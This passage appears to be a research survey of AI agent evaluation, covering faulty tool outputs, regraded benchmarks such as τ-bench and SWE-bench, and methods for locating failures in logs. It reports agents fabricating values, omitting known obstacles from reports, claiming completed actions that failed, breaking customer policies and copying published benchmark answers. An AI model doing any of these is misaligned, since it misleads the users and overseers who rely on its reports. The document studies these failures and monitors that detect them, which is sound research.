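The studies agree that reasoning made little difference to how often agents reached the goal. Removing reasoning left the share of correct answers at about 45.5%, and Kraishan's reasoning models recovered about as often as the others. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, the extra fabrications replaced cases where the agent had admitted failure. Written reasoning thus appears to make an agent more likely to admit that it couldn't get the answer, but not more likely to get it. Kraishan's study is too indirect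 to overturn that conclusion, but it is a good reason not to assume that a reasoning model will catch more tool faults than a similar model without reasoning.

### Asking the agent to check its results

Telling the agent to check what its tools return worked well in an early experiment. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems together with a wrong answer from a "calculator". The models often copied the wrong answer, sometimes with an invented justification. The researchers then added a short warning that the tool could be wrong and that the model should verify its output. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

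Kraishan added a similar line to the prompt, asking the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. Agents noticed wrong values in 60.6% of trials without the line and 59.6% with it.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Sun and colleagues gave each model one result to consider and everything it needed to redo the sum. Kraishan's agents were in the middle of a longer job and often couldn't work out the right value themselves, just as the March agent can't work out the sales in rows it has never seen. Unlike the first warning, Kraishan's line didn't say outright that the tool could be wrong, and the standard prompt already told agents to keep going if a tool behaved unexpectedly. Kraishan tried the line only on Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without its thinking phase, so other models might respond differently.

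When Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject the calculator's answer, a warning also made the smaller models start rejecting many correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning didn't always help with this task, because models sometimes miscopied the equation and then rejected a correct result.

Zhang and colleagues tried a stronger measure on three of the models they tested, requiring a separate step to assess whether each tool result was reliable before using it. All three models detected more errors and called the source tool again more often, in one case more than three times as often. But they completed only slightly more tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more.

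Kaynar and colleagues instead tested an honesty instruction, which told the agent to report missing data and never to state a value it hadn't got from a tool. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the system denied access to a file, but went from 38% to 40% when the data was truncated. The agent with half the rows did get its values from a tool, so it could follow the instruction and still report the wrong total.

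### Obstacles left out of the report

Even an agent that notices a fault may not tell the user about it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models failed more often than the older GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

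OpenAI treats this as a form of deception. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the two models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed a test called "Broken Search Tool" under deceptive interactions with users. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a summary from the newer card, which says that the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles". Silent ingestion is a different problem, because the agent hasn't noticed any obstacle to report.

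The difference affects how much a prompt can help. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. That fits the results for the honesty instruction, which helped when the agent had seen an error but not when its data was silently incomplete. An obstacle such as a missing file usually leaves an error message in the log, so someone can find the omission by comparing the log with the agent's final report.

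## Benchmark results that were graded again

Comparing a log with the agent's final report can show what the agent left out of its account of one run. Several teams have checked whole benchmarks in a similar way, by grading finished runs again with evidence that the original grading didn't use, such as the conversation, the company's rules or the quality of the code. They found passes that arguably shouldn't count and failures caused by flaws in the test.

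### Customer service that broke the rules

The simulated airline help desk where GPT-4 Turbo gave in to pushy customers is part of a benchmark called τ-bench (tau-bench). The agent must follow a written policy while it chats with a simulated customer and looks up and changes orders or bookings in a database. The grader mainly checks the outcome, such as whether the database ends up as it should, so an agent can pass even if it told the customer about a rule that doesn't exist.

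In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often passes like this occur. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task. An LLM judge, GPT-5, read each conversation along with the policy and the expected solution. It checked whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. A pass counted only if the judge found no violation of these six requirements.

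| Model | Retail, original | Retail, regraded | Airline, original | Airline, regraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the original passes involved at least one violation.

The judge was usually right about the violations it reported. The researchers read all 131 airline passes it had rejected and agreed with about 94% of the rejections. They also agreed with 89% of a random sample of 150 findings. Dropping the mistaken rejections would lower the 78% only to about 74%.

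These checks don't show how many violations the judge missed, though. This matters most for GPT-5, which graded its own conversations and had the best result. If it overlooked some of its own mistakes, they would be among the passes that nobody reread.

The rule for rejecting a pass is also strict. An agent that satisfies each of the six checks 95% of the time, independently, will fail at least one in 26% of runs. The rule also treats a badly described policy the same as a forbidden refund. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by their potential harm. The unweighted 27% for GPT-5 is the share of its passes with any violation, which is probably larger than the share an airline would want to undo.

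A few runs passed by accident because of how the test was set up. Sometimes the simulated customer approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action, but the run still passed.

### Code that passes its tests

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and submits a change, called a patch. The patch must then pass tests that the agent can't see. Most of the tests that check the fix come from the project developers' own patch.

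Maintainers, the people who run a project, read a patch before accepting it, even if it passes the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models, as they would in real life. The tests had passed 265 of these patches. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from an AI.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers decided than when the tests did, or 35 points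 lower without the adjustment.

Not all of these rejections mean that the test was wrong. Some maintainers objected to the style of the code, which the tests weren't meant to measure. Others found that the patch broke something else or didn't fix the bug, and those patches shouldn't count as passes. METR also points out that a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch, whereas each agent had one attempt. It doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

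Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether patches meet maintainers' standards. According to the company's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and defined what they would accept. Cognition reports 81% fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) than on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

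Tests can also miss security flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds, all using GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security-related programming tasks. In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

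Out of 1,030 usable runs, automatic tools flagged 252 patches that had passed the ordinary tests. Manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures, including 39 in which the agent had added a relevant but incomplete defence. In 48% of the confirmed cases the agent left out a protection the task called for, and in 31% its repair added a new weakness.

The 17% isn't a general failure rate, because the tasks aren't a representative sample. Bai and colleagues chose many of them to fill gaps in their catalogue of failures. The 1,030 runs also include patches that failed the tests, so the share among passing patches must be at least as high. Nobody reviewed the patches that the tools didn't flag. Some of the judgements were close. A second researcher classified 35 cases as clear failures, partial failures or false alarms, and agreed with the first on 28. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model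 from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

Four of the seven scaffolds used several agents, often with one reviewing another's work. In 87 of the 115 confirmed cases from these scaffolds, a reviewing agent had let the flaw through. We can't tell from these cases how often reviewing agents miss flaws, because the collection wouldn't include a flaw that a reviewer caught and the coding agent fixed.

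### Answers found instead of worked out

An agent can also pass a benchmark by finding a copy of the answers. Kirgis and colleagues describe web agents that were supposed to research questions but came across a published copy of the benchmark and used its answers. The answers were right and show that the agents can find things, but they are poor evidence of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

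The effect of such runs on a model's score depends on how the evaluator counts them. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs that it classed as cheating as failures. When METR counted the same runs as successes, the time horizon was more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

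### Faults in half of an airline test

Kirgis and colleagues searched the airline half of τ-bench for good work that the grader had marked as a failure. They had results on its 50 tasks from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The usual score for this benchmark is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task k times in a row. If an agent has tried a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimate for that task is

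C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs has C(8, 5) = 56 ways to choose five successes, out of C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose any five runs. Its pass^5 is therefore 22%, although its ordinary success rate is 80%. (Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, but that method overestimates on average when there are only a few runs.)

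Under this measure, an agent that succeeds at a task half the time gets almost no credit for it, because the chance of five successes in a row is about 3%. A fault that spoils only some runs of a task can therefore remove most of the credit for that task.

The team started with tasks on which fewer than 5% of runs succeeded and more capable agents did relatively worse. The second pattern is a good sign of a broken task, because stronger agents should do better on a task that is merely hard. The team then gave two LLM judges the logs of failed runs, the policy and the answer key, and asked whether the agent had caused the failure. Finally, they checked every task by hand.

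They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contradicts the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The simulated customer mixes up the direction of a flight |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | The tool for cabin upgrades changes the price but not the cabin |

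When Kirgis and colleagues left these tasks out, the average pass^5 of the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They say the original test understated the agents' ability by about half.

The doubling is less impressive than it looks, because removing half of the tasks will nearly double any average if the agents score close to zero on that half. The average was 20.8% over all 50 tasks and 40.0% over the 25 good ones, so it must have been 1.6% over the 25 faulty ones. The average would have risen just as much if those 25 tasks had been sound but too hard. Since the search began with tasks that almost no agents passed, a large rise was almost guaranteed.

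The case therefore depends on whether the 25 tasks are really broken, and the evidence that they are is fairly good. The team names a specific defect in each one. A group at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24, including 20 on the team's list. Two random lists of those sizes would share about 12. Leaving out only the 20 tasks on both lists would give an average of about 34%, still well above 20.8%.

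The LLM judges flagged far more tasks: 35 for GPT-5 and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who relied on either judge without a manual check would have discarded about two thirds of the benchmark.

Leaving out a broken task is also different from repairing it. Nobody knows how the agents would do on the repaired tasks. If they scored 40% on those as well, the average for the full test would be 40%. If the repaired tasks were harder and the agents scored 20% on them, the average would be 30%.

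The judges also looked only at failures, so their correction could only raise the score, and they couldn't have found the kind of passes that Cao and colleagues rejected. The two studies probably overlap. On the nine tasks whose answer key contradicts the policy, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. If Cao and colleagues used the same versions of those tasks, some of the violations they counted were required by the answer key.

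### Scoring bugs and scaffolds

An error in the scoring code can affect many tasks at once. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses for its time horizons, which led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. In January, METR (2026) removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its full collection and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, a shortcut was too easy or the scoring had errors. (Some of the changes were to the estimate of how long a person would take.)

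METR later found a mistake that had affected the same measure in the opposite direction. It was in regularization, a part of the statistical model that discourages extreme estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. There is no reason to think the two errors cancelled out, because one concerned how particular runs were marked and the other concerned the curve that METR fits to all the results.

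On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the scaffold and the grading both lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score. The model scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The benchmark's makers had run each paper's code only three times to set the range of accepted numerical answers, which made the range too narrow on some tasks. Kirgis and colleagues put the resulting underestimate for Opus 4.5 at 17%. After the new scaffold and a round of manual regrading, Princeton HAL declared the benchmark solved on its *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

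A score can also fall because some requests never reach the model. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5's score on one debugging test dropped from 86.2 to 25.9. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026), citing a report by the news site Decrypt, explains that Anthropic had added a safety classifier (a program that screens requests). The classifier sent anything that looked related to security to a different model, and the test scored every such task as zero. Only 3 of the 12 tasks, or 25%, reached Fable 5, so the model may well have done about as well as before on the tasks it received.

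This account is second-hand, and its figures don't fit perfectly. If nine of the twelve tasks scored zero, the share of tasks passed could be at most 25%, but the reported score was 25.9. If the explanation is right, the low score was wrong about the model but partly right about the product, since developers who asked for help with debugging did get a different model. It was only partly right because they still got an answer, which is usually worth more than zero.

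### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500 that seemed sound. For the next year and a half, companies reported their scores on it when they announced new models. OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training.

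For the audit, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required a detail that the description never mentioned. One task was to add a feature to the Python tool Pylint, and the tests called a new function by the exact name that the original developer had given it. An agent that gave the function another name would fail. In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for work that the description didn't include. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three. The other 7 had other faults.

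The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and a faulty test can make a task difficult. For the whole benchmark, the audit implies a rate of at least 16% (82 of 500), even if every unaudited task is sound. That is higher than an earlier estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which was confident that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

METR's maintainers seem to have found far fewer wrongful failures. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, on 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But with so few tasks, they would have had about a 23% chance of finding at most one such task even if the tests wrongly rejected a valid patch on 10% of tasks. The maintainers were also deciding whether to accept each patch, which is a higher standard than whether it works. They turned down about half of the AI patches that had passed the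 tests, so they would probably have turned down many working patches that had failed the tests.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) tested whether hidden names cause failures in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 larger programming tasks. In 25 of the tasks, a test depended on a name or file path that the agent could not infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. The groups with a dependency might have been harder for other reasons, so Ding also removed a single hidden name from the correct solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled.

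How common the problem is depends on how the benchmark was built. Ding checked four other benchmarks. The problem affected at least a third of the tasks when their descriptions came from release notes or an LLM's summary, and almost none when someone had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

### Passes on tasks that should be impossible

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task required a new option called "edit_only", which wasn't in the task description. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had introduced this option around version 4.1, and it guessed that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

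OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to get them to reveal what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 knew the solutions and might have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check for that in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

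Faulty tests lower a model's score, while contamination raises it. For example, suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, for a score of 80%, and 31 of those passes are on the 82 faulty tasks. It passed 369 of the 418 remaining tasks, or 88%. The reported score is eight points too low, even though it includes 31 passes that may have come only from memory. But the model may also have remembered some of the other 369, in which case 88% overstates its skill. Removing the faulty tasks doesn't correct for contamination, which also affects tasks with sound tests.

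OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

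This audit looked for tests that were too strict and tests that were too lenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space but whose hidden test required two. Other tests could pass an incomplete fix. The agents found overly lenient tests to be the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

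The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all the broken tasks except the lenient ones had been impossible, no model could have scored more than about 77%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks that even a correct solution would be expected to fail. They may have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered it from training or found it. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied the solution from the project's history.

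As of November 2026, both benchmarks are still in use, though OpenAI recommends neither. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that companies kept reporting the scores after finding signs of memorisation. OpenAI marked its SWE-Bench Pro result with an asterisk when it launched GPT-5.5 in April, and Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its checks had flagged some problems in both benchmarks. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI never published its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can exclude the broken tasks and calculate a corrected score. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include a record of its audits and, where part of a benchmark is cleaner, a second score for that part.

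### Whether the errors cancel

None of these studies shows that wrongful passes and wrongful failures roughly balance. Most of them looked for only one of the two errors. Kirgis and colleagues and OpenAI's first audit started from failures, so almost any error they found would raise a score. Cao and colleagues, Bai and colleagues and METR's main analysis started from passes, so their corrections could only lower it. To estimate the net error, an evaluator would have to regrade a random sample of passes and failures from the same benchmark by the same standard.

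Even if the errors balanced on average, they might not balance for each model. For example, a test might have 100 tasks, 16 of which are flawed because they require a hidden name. Model A passes 80 of the 84 sound tasks and none of the flawed ones, so it scores 80. Model B passes only 74 of the sound tasks, but it saw some of the original solutions in training and passes 10 of the flawed ones, so it scores 84. Model B ranks higher although it is worse on the sound tasks.

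Regrading sometimes changes the ranking of models or agents and sometimes doesn't. Ding found that leaving out the affected tests barely changed the ranking on SWE-Milestone, although those tests did favour agents that reproduced the original names. But on the retail tasks of τ-bench, Mistral-Large-3 was seven points ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking before Cao and colleagues regraded the passes and 11 points behind afterwards. Errors by the judge probably don't explain such a large reversal, unless the judge was much harsher on one model than on the other.

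A change of scaffold can also reverse the order. On CORE-Bench, the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the standard scaffold, ahead of the 42% for Opus 4.5. With Claude Code, the older model did worse than before and Opus 4.5 rose to 78%. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 on two scaffolds:

| Model | Terminus-2 (command line only) | Codex (OpenAI's own agent) |
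|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The two smaller models swap places, but with about 700 tasks, a one-point difference could easily be chance. The change in the gap between the largest and smallest models is much clearer. That gap is 13 points on one scaffold and less than 3 on the other, so a buyer deciding whether the largest model is worth the extra cost could reach opposite conclusions depending on the scaffold.

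Replacing SWE-Bench Pro with a new benchmark, DeepSWE, also changed Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, which combines several tests. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. Some of the change may reflect what DeepSWE measures and not just the faults of SWE-Bench Pro.

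When two scores differ by a small amount, it is useful to compare the difference with the number of doubtful tasks. The 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified are worth up to 16 points, while the best score on the benchmark rose by six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

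## Finding the fault from a log

People who regrade a benchmark can usually compare each run with an answer key, but an engineer who maintains a working product often has only the log. They may want to know whether a run failed, at which step it went wrong, and why.

Suppose the log of the March job has 40 steps. At step 3 the agent opens the sales file and receives 1,000 of its 2,000 rows. At step 12 it adds them up without checking how many there are, and at step 40 it submits a total of $51,000. Nothing in the log shows that the run failed, so somebody first has to suspect the total. Deciding which step went wrong is harder, because steps 3, 12 and 40 are all reasonable answers. Identifying the cause is hardest, because it means claiming that the run would have succeeded if something had been different, and the log records only what happened.

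The first error in a log may be harmless, such as a misspelled file name that the agent corrects at once. Or two faults may each be enough to spoil the result. If the agent's script also skips a column, the total stays wrong until both the file reader and the script are repaired. Changing one step can change everything the agent does afterwards, so an engineer can't work out the new result by editing the old log.

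### Telling that a run failed

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success in 9,876 customer service runs by eight families of models. The runs came from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. τ²-bench checks the final state of the environment, and 1,730 runs failed that check. Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. A run counted as a false success if that message had a phrase like "has been processed" and no admission like "I cannot". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases.

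| Type of task | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of things independently, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. The telecom tasks are only one set, with 15 false successes, and they also differ from the other sets in other ways. The rate of false successes also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

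A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two people who assigned these labels at random, in the same proportions, would agree about 47% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.84, close to the 0.86 that Advani reports.

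Advani then tested how well different monitors could tell false successes from real ones. Each monitor scored every run on how suspicious it looked. Advani compared the monitors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Scoring at random would give 0.5, and a perfect monitor would get 1.

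Five LLM judges read the logs with several different prompts. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message left out. Simple classifiers based on how often words and pairs of words occur reached 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that weren't in their training data.

Advani's explanation is that the judges rely on confident closing messages. Three of them rated runs ending with a claim of completion as much more successful than runs ending with an admission of failure, whatever the actual outcome. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the last message raised the AUROC of four judges by less than 0.08 and lowered that of the fifth.

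Errors in the answer key could also make the judges look worse than they are. If the key is wrong, as it was in some tasks of the original airline test, an agent may correctly report a finished booking and still get the label "false success". A judge that accepts this report is then marked wrong. The human check wouldn't have caught this, because it covered how the agent ended the conversation, not whether the key was correct.

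The classifier looks useful as a filter for human review. If people review the most suspicious 10% of runs, they find 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs they review are false alarms. Advani's figure for the best judge is only 13%, but the two figures aren't comparable because false successes were much more common in the judge's test runs. The precision figures imply that they made up about 45% of the judge's runs and about 7% of the classifier's. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of the runs can find at most 22% of them. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier's AUROC is still clearly higher.

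But the classifier doesn't transfer well. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. A similar classifier reached 0.95 on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents use personal apps, but it only had to separate false successes from failures the agent reported. A company's monitor has to separate false successes from real ones. The judges are also old for late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

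Another option is to examine the agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes at each step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how far these were from the activations in successful runs. On τ-bench this gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for counting the steps. An LLM judge did no better than chance and called 99% of the runs failures. But on failures where no tool had returned an error, the AUROC of the internal measure was only 0.62. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model don't have.

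### Finding the step

Much of the work on locating errors starts from the Who&When data set, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels, and settled those by discussion.

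GPT-4o then tried to find the same agents and steps. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often, 14.2% of the time, when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would have been right about 11.6% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

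These results are from 2025, and a newer model would probably do better. The labels are a more lasting problem. The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment, but the experts didn't run it and had to judge from the log what would have happened. The definition also assumes that the agents act correctly after the corrected step, so taken literally, it makes the first mistake decisive even if that mistake was harmless.

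*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In the March job, this is step 40, because the agent could still have counted the rows at any time before it submitted its answer. Under the definition in Who&When, the failure step is step 12, where the agent made its first mistake by adding up the rows without counting them. Neither definition identifies step 3, where the file reader dropped half of the data, although an engineer would most want to know about that step.

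The choice of definition can make the task look easier than it is. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96% of the time on the data they examined, without reading the log. In their own collection of τ-bench runs, they used replay to look for a database change that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In the rest, the agent had stopped without doing the job, and the label marked where it stopped, near the end of the log. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

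They therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that uses only a step's position. Several published systems still clearly beat that rule. The comparison would be a useful check on *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026), a small, fast system that finds faulty steps in Who&When more accurately than methods based on language models. StepFinder uses a step's position as one of its inputs, so some of its accuracy may come from position alone.

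### Sorting failures by type

Engineers can learn what usually goes wrong by sorting failures into types. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used list of 14 failure types, based on a study of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. The types fall into three groups: poor specification of the system, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the results. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.88 between people and 0.77 between people and an LLM annotator.

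Agreement can be much lower on other questions. When Kirgis and colleagues had LLM judges look for faulty tasks in the airline test, GPT-5 agreed with the manual check on 36 of 50 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40. The manual check had marked exactly half of the tasks as faulty, so chance agreement was 50% and the kappas were 0.44 and 0.60. The MAST annotators had also worked out their definitions together, and people who hadn't taken part in that might agree less.

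Even perfect agreement on a type wouldn't establish a cause. Two readers might both classify the March run as poor checking, although adding up the same 1,000 rows again wouldn't have helped. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers who blame something in an agent's history should support the claim with an experiment in which they restore the run to an earlier point, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the agent continue.

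### Rerunning from a changed step

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used this kind of experiment to test how well models diagnose failures. They simulated the back office of an online shop with software that can restore any earlier state exactly. They collected 62 failed runs by small models and gave the logs to 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They told each model that the run had failed, but not why, and required it to choose one step and one replacement action.

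The software then restored the state just before that step, checking that every earlier tool result was identical to the original. It carried out the new action and let the original agent continue from there, five times in all. It also did this five times with the agent's own original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help. When Canale and Soulis reran the failures from a random step without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. They therefore score each diagnosis by the difference:

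repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and the lowest score was 32.3. No difference between models was clear after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting.

In one example, the agent had to refund a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it, but the email was missing or incomplete. Replacing the email at step 43 led to success in five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five for the original email. Two models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to success in three out of five, compared with none for the original step. Another model tried to repair the run by changing the amount of a refund at step 42, but the agent then failed every time, compared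 with three successes out of five for the original refund.

The example also shows that a successful repair doesn't identify a single cause, because changes at two different steps worked. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, an engineer can repair the run at either step. That may be enough for somebody who wants a working product, but explaining why the agent skipped the policy requires further evidence.

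Models that agreed with other readers also didn't necessarily find repairs that worked. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but came eighth in repairs. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1, even though that rule had done very well on earlier data sets.

Without the control runs, an engineer who reruns the agent can end up blaming almost any step. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as responsible if at least one of them leads to success. Suppose an engineer tries five replacements that make no difference, and the agent succeeds in 27.7% of reruns with no change. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.723⁵, or about 80%. At the 6.9% rate that Canale and Soulis cite from another data set, the chance is still about 30%.

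Changing one step at a time also can't find two faults that are each enough to cause the failure. With the broken file reader and the script that skips a column, repairing either one alone changes nothing, so neither appears responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit. It considers every order in which an engineer could make the repairs, and credits each repair with the improvement it makes at that point. If the engineer repairs the file reader first, the total becomes correct only when they repair the script too, so the script repair gets all the credit. In the other order, the file reader repair gets it, so on average each fault is half responsible. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of steps, so in a long run an engineer can only estimate the shares from a sample.

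An experiment that takes less compute than a full rerun keeps the agent's history fixed, changes what the agent sees at one point, and compares only its next decisions. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this method because later steps in a full rerun can differ for unrelated reasons. The method can show that missing information changed a decision, but not that supplying it would have made the run succeed.

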